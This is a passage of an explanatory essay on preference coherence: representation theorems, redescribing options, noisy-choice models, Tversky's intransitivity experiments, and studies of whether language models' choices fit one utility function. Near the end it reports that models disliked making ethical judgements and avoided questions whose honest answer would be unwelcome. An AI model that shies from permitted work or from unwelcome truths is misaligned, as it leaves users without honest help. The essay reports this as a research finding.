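Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ can both be reached from two different states, and the policy goes to $X$ from one and to $Y$ from the other. If both moves are optimal, $X$ and $Y$ have the same value, and so do the final states that the policy reaches from them. Each such inconsistency adds an equation. If the equations link all the final states, they must all have the same value. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for some set of values that are not all equal.

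A uniform utility function is still a utility function, so even here no policy is strictly incoherent. If the agent stays put, either it doesn't care where it ends up or it is choosing badly. To tell which, we need some independent knowledge of its values. If we know that A is worth 10 units more to it than C, then by staying in C it loses at least 10 units. Wentworth points out that the theorem extends to approximately optimal agents. If the agent's choices come within $\varepsilon$ of the best, an inconsistent choice between $X$ and $Y$ means that their values differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

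Wentworth thinks that people who call coherence trivial usually misunderstand it, but exempts Shah, who knew the limits of the construction and used it to make a different point. If the agent can also collect rewards along the way, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards, because we can reward each action enough to outweigh everything that comes later. Wentworth compares this to electric fields. Any field is possible with the right arrangement of charges, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges. Similarly, coherence constrains an agent that acts now for a distant goal, with nothing of value in between.

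The theorem is a "toy" because it leaves out uncertainty. If the agent can't observe the whole state, the proof fails.

### When are two choices the same choice?

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one commenter imagined a building with two prize rooms. An agent goes to room A if it enters by the front door and room B if it enters by the side door, although it could reach either room from both doors. If only the room matters, this is inconsistent unless the rooms are equally good. But suppose each state includes a record of how the agent got there, and walking straight ahead earns 3 extra points. Room A reached from the front is now a different state from room A reached from the side, and the policy is optimal. Wentworth agreed with a more general version of this point from another commenter, Steve Byrnes. If the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes lead to the same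 final state, every route is the best way to get where it leads.

In the real world, nobody is in exactly the same situation twice, if only because the second time they remember the first. This makes coherence hard to test however we define the options. If utility can depend on whole histories, all behaviour is coherent. If it can depend only on the state of the world at a moment, no choice strictly speaking ever recurs, so no two choices conflict. That restriction also rules out ordinary aims, such as never telling a lie, since a lie may leave no trace in the final state. An agent's beliefs can also make seemingly incoherent choices sensible. The academic, for example, would have been acting sensibly if they had believed that the third trade came with a million dollars.

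In practice, observers ignore small differences, such as a few minutes on the clock, but the axioms do not determine which differences are small. Byrnes considers the physical version of the problem a technicality. Because the laws of physics are reversible, a wish never to use one's little finger corresponds in principle to some extremely complicated condition on air molecules in 2050. But different histories can produce the same measurable outcome. For example, someone who cares what a ledger shows in 2050 could do as they please for 25 years and then hack the ledger.

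Another commenter argued that whether a system counts as an optimiser always depends on which properties of the world we look at, and asked why a superintelligent AI should be an optimiser with respect to the ones that interest us. Wentworth's older answer was that developers will train systems to use resources efficiently because they care about those resources. Wentworth now prefers to say that any system that carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over distant things, and that this requires only a notion of space and time. The commenter replied that one could still make any system fit, given enough freedom in describing the distant things. Both of Wentworth's answers rely on facts about particular systems, or about how people build them, that are not part of any representation theorem.

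Experiments on language models avoid part of the difficulty. If a model starts each conversation afresh, the experimenter can put it in exactly the same situation repeatedly, which is impossible with a person. But to look for a cycle, the experimenter has to offer the parrot beside different outcomes in different prompts, and assume that the parrot is the same option each time.

### Redescribing the options

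Anyone who rejects that assumption can get rid of any cycle. Suppose a model chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. Write $x_y$ for "$x$ when offered beside $y$", and so on. The following utilities fit all three choices:

$$u(x_y) = u(y_z) = u(z_x) = 1, \qquad u(y_x) = u(z_y) = u(x_z) = 0.$$

There are now six options instead of three, and none appears in more than one comparison, so the choices cannot conflict. We could redescribe the academic's contracts in the same way, but the academic would still be \$60 poorer.

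Some redescriptions are obviously reasonable. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses two examples from the economist Amartya Sen. In the first, someone offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one, but takes the small one when only the small and medium slices are on offer. This breaks the rule that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen from a smaller set that contains it. But the person is avoiding the biggest slice on offer each time, out of politeness. In the second, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because they have learned something about the acquaintance from the extra option.

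The violation disappears if the middle slice is described as "the largest" in one case and "the next to largest" in the other. Baccelli and Mongin object that the axiom then holds only vacuously, because the two sets of options no longer overlap. They want a redescription to come with a worked-out theory that preserves the axiom and yields the choices people make.

Allais's lotteries show how demanding this is. Suppose that winning nothing after turning down a sure \$2,400 is worse than simply winning nothing. Let the first outcome have a utility of −1 and the second a utility of 0, with 0.96 for \$2,400 and 1 for \$2,500. The sure thing $L_2$ then beats $L_1$ by 0.960 to 0.954, and $L_3$ beats $L_4$ by 0.330 to 0.326, as most people's choices require. Such numbers are easy to find for four lotteries, but when Baccelli and Mongin developed the idea using existing theories of regret and disappointment,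 they could not both keep the axiom and reproduce Allais's choices. They had more success with the Ellsberg paradox, which concerns bets with unknown odds, but they had to redescribe the states of the world as well as the outcomes.

Philosophers have proposed rules for when two outcomes count as different. John Broome's rule is that they differ only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson similarly treats them as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all such limits. Suppose someone irrationally prefers $x$ to $y$, and pays to get $x$. On Broome's rule this person fails to maximise expected utility, but Schwarz thinks the fault is in their desire, and that they are doing exactly what they should, given what they want. He accepts that any behaviour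 then fits expected utility theory, because one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in that way.

Schwarz attributes much of the disagreement to different interests. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they define utility over material goods. Philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's goals, whatever they are. Someone testing an AI system is closer to the economists, since they cannot diagnose anything with a theory that fits every possible result. A reasonable policy is to fix the descriptions of the options before the test, and to accept a new description afterwards only if it predicts choices that it was not designed to explain. A description that mentions politeness passes, because it predicts that a polite person will also leave the largest pear. The description "$x$ when offered beside $y$" predicts nothing about any other choice,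 and descriptions like "the parrot, when listed first" would let a model that always answers "A" count as coherent.

### One behaviour, many goals

Grace's reply to Shah relied on the agent's actual preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour reveals little about those preferences if the agent may be irrational. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into a policy $\pi$ and contains all of the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

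For any policy and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward. Three of the pairs that fit any given person are especially simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces $\pi$ anyway.
- Each action in $\pi$ earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is essentially Shah's construction, and it makes the person perfectly rational.
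- Each action in $\pi$ earns −1 and every other action earns 0, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The person is now as irrational as possible.

Every sensible account of a person, $(p, R)$, has an opposite that fits their behaviour equally well. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. The pair $(-p, -R)$ then produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$. For example, a chess champion may want to win and play superbly, or may want to lose and keep choosing moves that defeat that aim. Watching more games won't settle which is true, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

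A preference for simple explanations does not exclude accounts that sound contrived, such as the champion who keeps failing to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Given any pair that fits the behaviour, a few extra instructions, such as a couple of minus signs for the mirror image, produce each of the three in the list, so all three are close to the shortest possible.

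They also argue that a sensible account is much longer because it has to describe biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to specify the size of this bias for each person and product. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong summarises the argument by saying that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does.

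This is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If the behaviour really does come from a goal and a flawed way of pursuing it, a sensible account could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The three odd pairs would then be slightly longer, because each has to contain a specification of the behaviour. A critic can add that physicists still rely on simplicity despite a similar problem, since one could put everything that ever happens into the initial conditions and leave the laws of nature empty. These arguments do not rule out the mirror image, because its description is at most a few symbols longer, and a difference that small can depend on the programming language.

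Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions that can't be derived from behaviour, for example that people are usually good at getting what they want in simple situations. People often agree about one another's goals because they share such assumptions. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong makes the stronger claim that having preferences is an interpretation we adopt towards an agent, not a fact about it. An AI that could predict human behaviour perfectly might conclude that humans are fully rational, and Armstrong says it "would not be wrong". The theorem doesn't establish this stronger claim, because it concerns only behaviour, and facts about how a brain or a neural network produces its choices might favour one pair over the others.

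A preference cycle is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a violin, a violin over a bicycle, and a bicycle over a parrot. Its choices might accurately reflect cyclic preferences. Or it might rank the parrot first, the violin second and the bicycle third, and have chosen the bicycle over the parrot by mistake. Two other rankings, one with the violin first and one with the bicycle first, also fit the choices if one of them was a mistake.

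### What a failed test refutes

A researcher must make at least four further assumptions to conclude from the model's three answers that it is not an expected-utility agent. Any of these assumptions could be false, and a false one could explain the cycle.

| Assumption | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|
| Preferences are stable | The model ranked the outcomes differently in different conversations |
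| Options are fixed | A parrot beside a violin was not the same option as a parrot beside a bicycle |
| The noise model is right | The researcher mistook a chance majority for a preference |
| Answers express preference | The model answered "A" out of habit |

If the model is an expected-utility agent and all four assumptions hold, there should be no cycle. A cycle therefore shows that at least one of these five claims is false, but not which one.

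The cycle is stronger evidence against the first claim when the researcher has checked the other four more thoroughly. Suppose the researcher initially gives the model a 50% chance of being an expected-utility agent, and gives each of the other four claims an independent 90% chance of being true. Suppose also that a cycle never appears if all five claims are true, and is equally likely under every combination in which at least one is false. After seeing a cycle, the researcher should still give about a 26% chance that the model is an expected-utility agent. If better controls raise the probability of each of the other four claims to 99%, that figure falls to about 4%.

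## How can noisy choices be told from inconsistent preferences?

Random errors can produce a cycle in an agent's choices even when its ranking of the options never changes. Suppose an agent ranks a parrot above a violin and a violin above a bicycle, but picks the wrong member of any pair 10% of the time, with each error independent of the others. If a researcher asks about each pair once, the answers form a cycle in two cases. The agent may err only on the parrot against the bicycle, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%, or it may err on both of the other pairs but not on that one, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%. A cycle therefore appears in 9% of *triads*, or sets of three options.

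An agent that tosses a coin for every answer shows a cycle in 25% of triads, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. An agent with cyclic preferences that errs as often as the ranker shows a cycle 73% of the time.

So one observed cycle favours the coin-flipper over the ranker by 25 to 9, or about 2.8 to 1. One triad without a cycle favours the ranker by 91 to 75, or about 1.2 to 1. We can multiply these ratios when the triads have no pair in common. One cycle in ten such triads favours the ranker by about 2 to 1, and two cycles in ten favour the coin-flipper by about 1.6 to 1.

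Multiplying the odds from each triad gives the wrong answer when triads share a pair. Suppose an agent with the same error rate ranks four options $a, b, c, d$. The triads $abd$ and $acd$ share the pair $a$ and $d$, so if the agent errs on that pair, it will probably show a cycle in both. Overall, it has a 6.6% chance of showing two cycles, against 6.3% for a coin-flipper, so seeing both cycles barely helps us distinguish the two. If we treated the triads as independent, we would get odds of nearly 8 to 1 in favor of the coin-flipper.

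Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give an extreme case. An agent choosing among the numbers 0 to 101 prefers the larger number, except that it prefers 0 to 101. That single reversal creates 100 cycles. If the agent instead prefers 0 to 2, there is only one cycle, though the agent is just as close to a perfect ranking.

Asking the same question twice helps distinguish noise from inconsistent preferences. As Birnbaum explains in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), an agent with error rate $e$ contradicts itself on a repeated question with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is 18% when $e$ is 10%. A researcher can therefore estimate the error rate without assuming that the agent's preferences are transitive. If the error rate is the same for every pair, an agent with a consistent ranking should show cycles in a share $e(1-e)$ of triads,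 which is half its rate of self-contradiction. An agent that contradicts itself on 18% of repeated questions should then show cycles in 9% of triads, so if it shows them in 30%, this kind of noise doesn't explain its choices.

Repeated questions also separate rankers from coin-flippers much better than a single triad does. A researcher who labels an agent a coin-flipper after one cycle in one triad correctly identifies 25% of coin-flippers and mislabels 9% of rankers. If the researcher instead asks about ten pairs twice each, and applies the label to any agent that contradicts itself on more than three pairs, the test identifies 83% of coin-flippers and still mislabels 9% of rankers. This test takes 20 questions instead of three.

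### Models of noisy choice

A constant error rate is only one possible kind of noise. Let $P_{xy}$ be the probability that the agent chooses $x$ over $y$, so that $P_{yx} = 1 - P_{xy}$. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a model that requires some fixed ranking such that $P_{xy} \geq \lambda$ whenever $x$ ranks above $y$. The ranker fits this model with $\lambda = 0.9$.

Other models make errors more common when two options are nearly equal in value. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each option a utility and lets the choice depend on the difference:

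$$P_{xy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

If the system chooses $x$ over $y$ 73% of the time and $y$ over $z$ 73% of the time, each gap in utility is 1. The gap between $x$ and $z$ is then 2, so the system must choose $x$ over $z$ 88% of the time.

When only two answers are possible, softmax has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with the gap between the answers' scores divided by the temperature. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling from softmax is equivalent to adding a random shock, scaled by the temperature, to each score and choosing the answer with the highest total. A language model's preferences may still not fit Bradley-Terry, because the scores are specific to one prompt and Bradley-Terry requires each option to have the same utility in every comparison.

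In the *Thurstone model*, each option's value varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and the agent takes whichever option has the higher value at that moment. If $x$ has mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and the values vary independently, then

$$P_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model of this type to their language models' choices.

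Two weaker conditions restrict the choice probabilities without specifying the shape of the noise. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that

$$P_{xy} \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_{yz} \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \implies P_{xz} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

It holds exactly when some utility function gives the higher number to whichever option the agent chooses more often. *Strong stochastic transitivity* starts from the same two premises but requires more:

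$$P_{xz} \geq \max(P_{xy}, P_{yz}).$$

All of these except the Thurstone model describe an agent's choices by a single fixed order or scale, and even Thurstone's bell curves have fixed centres. In a *mixture of rankings*, the agent may have no settled order at all. On each trial it draws a complete ranking at random and answers accordingly. If it draws ranking $R$ with probability $p_R$, then

$$P_{xy} = \sum_{R:\ x \text{ above } y} p_R.$$

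This is a random utility model in the broad sense, and it includes Bradley-Terry and Thurstone as special cases. Any probabilities $p_R$ are allowed, but the resulting choices must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1.$$

To see why, suppose $x$ ranks above $y$ in 90% of draws, and $y$ above $z$ in 90%. Both rankings must hold in at least 80% of draws, and in all of those $x$ also ranks above $z$. So $x$ must beat $z$ at least 80% of the time.

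For up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits some mixture of rankings if and only if it satisfies every triangle inequality. The allowed probabilities form a flat-sided solid with one corner for each ranking, called the *linear ordering polytope*. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), the companion paper to Regenwetter and colleagues' article, reports that describing it fully takes 910 inequalities for six options and 87,472 for seven.

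### Where the models disagree

Regenwetter and colleagues describe a professor who teaches in three buildings. Whenever a student offers two meeting places, the professor picks the nearer one. Ordered by distance, nearest first, the places rank $xyz$ from the first building, $yzx$ from the second and $zxy$ from the third. If each ranking applies a third of the time, the professor chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, each two thirds of the time.

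These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though the professor has a transitive ranking at every moment. This is the same paradox that produced a cycle in the company board's majority votes, except that the rankings differ between days rather than between directors. If the student asks about each pair once, each time on a randomly chosen day, the answers form a cycle a third of the time, which is more often than if the professor answered by flipping a coin.

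A second professor chooses $x$ over $y$ 90% of the time, $y$ over $z$ 90% of the time, and $x$ over $z$ 70% of the time. These choices look more sensible and satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. Any mixture that matches the first two rates ranks $x$ above $z$ at least 80% of the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity can fail even when each option has a fixed average value. For example, $x$, $y$ and $z$ in a Thurstone model might have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. Then $y$ beats $z$ almost every time, but the value of $x$ varies so much that it beats $y$ only 54% of the time and $z$ only 58% of the time. The condition would require $x$ to beat $z$ almost every time too.

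| Source of the choices | $P_{xy}$ | $P_{yz}$ | $P_{xz}$ | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking, 10% errors | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Bradley-Terry, gaps of 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Thurstone, unequal variances | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.58 | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| First professor | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fails | Fails | Holds |
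| Second professor | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Coin-flipper | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Holds | Holds | Holds |

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) states that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy the strong condition. This is true of the models the paper discusses, in which every option's noise comes from the same distribution, but not of Thurstone models in general or of mixtures. A violation of the strong condition therefore doesn't rule out a single utility scale unless the researcher has reason to think all the options are equally noisy.

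The mixture model lets preferences vary, but its triangle inequalities are harder to satisfy by chance than the other main condition, weak stochastic transitivity. With three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of choice probabilities satisfy the triangle inequalities, and three quarters satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. With five options, the shares fall to about 5% and 12%.

### Tversky's gamblers

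Psychologists have argued about these distinctions since the 1960s, mostly over one experiment. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles. He made five gambles, from $a$, a 7/24 chance of \$5.00, to $e$, an 11/24 chance of \$4.00. Each step raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability were easy to overlook. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours, and the better odds when they were far apart.

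Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times, with irrelevant gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. One student chose $a$ over $b$ 75% of the time, $b$ over $c$ 85%, $c$ over $d$ 80% and $d$ over $e$ 85%, but chose $a$ over $e$ only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky found the violation statistically significant for five.

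In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected the students who seemed to ignore small differences in the most important quality, 15 out of 36. Their choices formed cycles in 30.7% of triads, compared with the 19.9% expected if weak stochastic transitivity held. None of them realised that their choices were intransitive, and a few denied it and asked to see the record.

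An agent whose ranking varies can violate the weak condition even if every ranking is transitive, as the first professor shows. Tversky believed that variability alone could not explain such violations. He also used the standard chi-square test, which is not valid here because when choices break the weak condition, the transitive probabilities that fit them best usually lie on a boundary, with some at exactly 50%. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found that only one student's violation was significant.

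Regenwetter and colleagues then tested Tversky's data against the mixture model. Six of the eight students made choices that broke at least one triangle inequality, but the violations were statistically significant for only one of them. The student whose percentages appear above broke six of the 20 inequalities, yet random variation would produce a departure this large about a third of the time ($p = 0.34$). Another student broke only one, but the evidence against the mixture model was slightly stronger ($p = 0.20$). Several small violations can be weaker evidence than one large one because random variation is more likely to produce small violations.

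Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened. Each person faced three sets of five gambles and chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the mixture model significantly, about as many as chance would produce, and both came from the same person. To check whether the test could detect violations, the researchers simulated choices from 1,000 sets of probabilities outside the polytope, and the test rejected the model for 76.6% of them.

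Counting cycles would have led to a very different conclusion. The data sets that passed contained up to 55 cyclic triads out of 200, and choosing by coin toss would produce about 50.

### Are there any real cycles?

Birnbaum agrees that there is little evidence for intransitive preferences, but argues that choice proportions can't show whether preferences are transitive. Suppose two people each choose between $x$ and $y$, $y$ and $z$, and $z$ and $x$ in 100 blocks of trials. The first follows the rankings $xyz$, $yzx$ and $zxy$ in about a third of the blocks each. The second chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$ in 66 blocks, and the reverse cycle in the other 34. Their choice proportions are almost identical and satisfy the triangle inequality, even though the second person is intransitive in every block.

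Telling these two people apart requires looking at which answers occur together. Birnbaum prefers a *true-and-error model*, in which a person has fixed, possibly cyclic, preferences within a block and makes independent errors. Regenwetter and colleagues instead assume that every answer is an independent draw. Their own data cast doubt on this, because for 15 of the 18 participants, blocks close together in time were more alike than blocks far apart, as one would expect if preferences drift.

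In an earlier experiment by Birnbaum and a colleague, 327 people chose twice between the gambles in each pair. The data for all ten pairs violated the assumption of independent choices but fitted the assumption of independent errors. They estimated that only 1% of people had truly intransitive preferences in the triad they analysed.

Putting each question to a language model in a separate conversation prevents drift, but it also eliminates the blocks. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) ran each trial separately so that no choice could influence another. Answers collected this way reveal only the choice probabilities, so a model that draws a new ranking for each conversation could produce exactly the same data as one that draws a new cycle.

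Response times give another way to separate noise from preference in people. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) starts from the well-established finding that people are slower and less consistent when two options are close in value. If cycles come from noise, they should usually include at least one slow choice. But among the cycles in each person's majority choices, an average of 54% in one existing data set and 90% in another consisted entirely of fast choices. A stricter analysis, which combines response times with choice frequencies and makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, also found many cycles that the researchers attribute to the preferences themselves. This check can't be applied directly to a language model that answers with a single token, because the model takes about as long on a hard question as on an easy one.

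Researchers can also design options to provoke cycles. For example, suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: \$2, \$4 or \$9; \$1, \$6 or \$8; and \$3, \$5 or \$7. The first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, the second has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the third, and the third has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the first. Someone who always prefers the lottery that is more likely to pay more therefore has cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice. Birnbaum later argued that a mixture of transitive preferences, with errors added, could also explain their results.

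The dispute persists partly because the two sides disagree about how a transitive person's choices can vary. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's task in which many people predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. That result counts against the view that people have one fixed ranking and make ordinary errors, but it is compatible with the view that they switch among several transitive rankings.

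### What a fair test needs

The same choices can fail one noise model and pass another, so a researcher should state the model before collecting the data. Otherwise, the researcher can easily explain away a failure by switching from a fixed ranking to a mixture of rankings. The test should also cover all the triads jointly. Five options allow 20 three-option cycles, and a researcher who picks out the most striking one afterwards will often find that it looks significant by chance alone.

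An agent with no preferences, such as one that flips a coin, is the hardest case for every test of transitivity. It satisfies all the conditions in the table, so passing them is no evidence that an agent ranks anything. The weak condition is also hard to test when choice probabilities are near 50%. If a researcher asks a coin-flipper each question 21 times and uses the majority answer, a quarter of triads still show a cycle, and asking 2,001 times doesn't reduce that share.

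Song and colleagues use a *Bayes factor* to compare how well two models predict the data, one transitive and one that permits any choice probabilities. They count a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. A Bayes factor can thus support transitivity, which a p-value can only fail to reject. But a high factor doesn't rule out random choice. For five options, mixtures of rankings occupy about 5% of the space of choice probabilities, so a perfect fit gives a factor of about 20 if the rival model treats the whole space as equally likely. Coin-flipping produces nearly as high a factor, given enough repeats, because probabilities of 50% lie well inside the region that mixtures of rankings occupy. The researcher therefore needs a separate test of whether the choices differ from coin-flipping,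 with enough repeats to detect the difference.

Under forced choice, an agent may also fail the test because it has a tie or a preferential gap, even if it has no cycle. The mixture model assumes that the agent strictly ranks all the options on every trial. Five options have 120 such rankings, but 154,303 transitive relations once ties and gaps are allowed. Allowing "no preference" as an answer would help to separate ties and gaps from cycles.

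Finally, the researcher should report the size of a violation as well as its p-value. Suppose a language model chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, each 51% of the time. A researcher can easily ask a language model each question about 10,000 times, which is enough to make each of these majorities statistically significant. If the model made each choice 99% of the time, the majorities would be significant after far fewer repeats. The 51% cycle is one percentage point away from coin-tossing and fits a mixture of rankings, while the 99% cycle is 49 points away and no mixture of rankings comes close to it.

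## Do language models' choices fit a single utility function?

The best evidence that language models' choices fit a single utility function is that the largest models rarely have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three outcomes at random and calculated how likely each model's preferences were to form a cycle. The probability was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices and 9% for choices that follow a fixed ranking but get each comparison wrong 10% of the time.

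### One scale for 500 outcomes

The varied outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty rates and an asteroid strike that devastates Earth. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about repeatedly, so an algorithm selected the pairs. It started with random pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a Thurstone model, which gives each outcome an average utility and a spread. It then paired outcomes that had similar averages and few comparisons so far, asked the language model to choose between them, and fitted the utilities again.

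A Thurstone model with 1,000 adjustable numbers can partly match even random answers, so Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had not used for fitting. Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model, so in the larger models a single set of utilities could predict new choices. In the two models they tested for this, changing the temperature hardly altered the average utilities.

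Larger models also split their answers less evenly between the two options in a pair. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice can't reveal a preferential gap. An agent could also choose decisively in every pair and still pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

A 1% cycle rate is easier to achieve than it looks, because the outcomes are so different. If a model prefers both a kayak and a horse to an asteroid strike, those three outcomes can't form a cycle, however erratically it chooses between the kayak and the horse. For example, a model might sort the 500 outcomes into five grades of equal size, from dreadful to wonderful, always choosing the higher grade and choosing at random when two outcomes have the same grade. Only triads within a single grade, about 4% of the total, could then form cycles. About a quarter of those would, so the overall rate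 would be just under 1%. A utility function that recorded only the five grades would predict about 90% of this model's choices. The low cycle rate is therefore good evidence that a model places the outcomes on a single rough scale, but weak evidence about finer distinctions.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility while the model processed only that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This matters for the problem of redescription, because a value predicted from the parrot alone can't depend on what the experimenter offers beside it. The probe results don't show that the model uses this information when it chooses.

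### Lotteries, means and ends

Ranking outcomes requires only that preferences be complete and transitive. To test for expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility for each lottery as if it were one more outcome, then compared it with the average utility of the lottery's prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two was smaller in larger models, including for lotteries with unstated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 roughly matched the average utility of each possible candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

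This test is stricter than the axioms in one respect. The spacing of Thurstone utilities comes from how often a model picks one option over another, whereas the spacing of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities comes from choices among lotteries. Suppose that, for any two lotteries, an agent picks the one with the higher expected utility more often than not, but makes fewer mistakes when both lotteries are good than when both are bad. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms, but the fitted utility of a lottery won't match the probability-weighted average of the fitted utilities of its outcomes.

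In another respect the test is lenient, because it measures an average error. In Allais's lotteries, let \$0 have a utility of 0, \$2,500 a utility of 1 and \$2,400 a utility of 33/34. An expected-utility agent is then indifferent within both pairs, and even the slightest added preference for certainty produces the choices that violate independence. A model could therefore make Allais's choices and still have an average error close to zero.

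Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two endings with different probabilities. If a model values a starting situation for what it leads to, that situation's utility should equal the expected utility of the endings. Larger models came closer to this. As a control, the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, under which, for instance, working hard made a promotion less likely. The match was then much worse, which shows that the formula doesn't fit just any set of numbers.

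Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Naming a close second counted as a miss, so the 60% figure understates how closely the answers followed the fitted utilities. Still, the utilities failed to identify almost 40% of the largest models' answers.

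### Choices that a model must carry out

Those answers had no consequences for the model. Wang and colleagues made each of 20 models do the task it chose, and still found strong and fairly consistent preferences.

One experiment used 200 Quora-style questions in ten categories. Nine categories contained real questions. For the tenth, "leisure", the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then used another model to invent questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred leisure questions to all the others, often by a wide margin, and all 20 models disliked making ethical judgements and recommending products. A model would typically choose its favourite category over its least favourite about 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

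A second experiment used professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations. Models tended to choose scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. In a third experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. When tedious and creative tasks were matched for length, models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors.

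The leisure result is the strongest evidence for coherence because two quite different measurements agree. What a model writes without a task predicts which task it chooses when it has to pick one. This agreement is hard to explain as an artefact of forced choice.

Wang and colleagues' study is a weaker test of whether one utility function covers all of a model's choices, because it compared each question only with its counterparts in the other nine categories. The 200 questions therefore form 20 separate groups of ten, and the study could not detect inconsistencies between groups. Wang and colleagues also counted cycles in the raw choices, including cycles caused by a habit of choosing whichever option appeared first or second. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two professional tasks by 257 to 1. Because the experimenters shuffled the order, a model that always takes the first option produces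 cycles in a quarter of triads, the same rate as a model that chooses at random. Wang and colleagues argue that such a model is incoherent whatever the cause, whereas Mazeika and colleagues treat the habit as indifference.

### Strengthening one feature at a time

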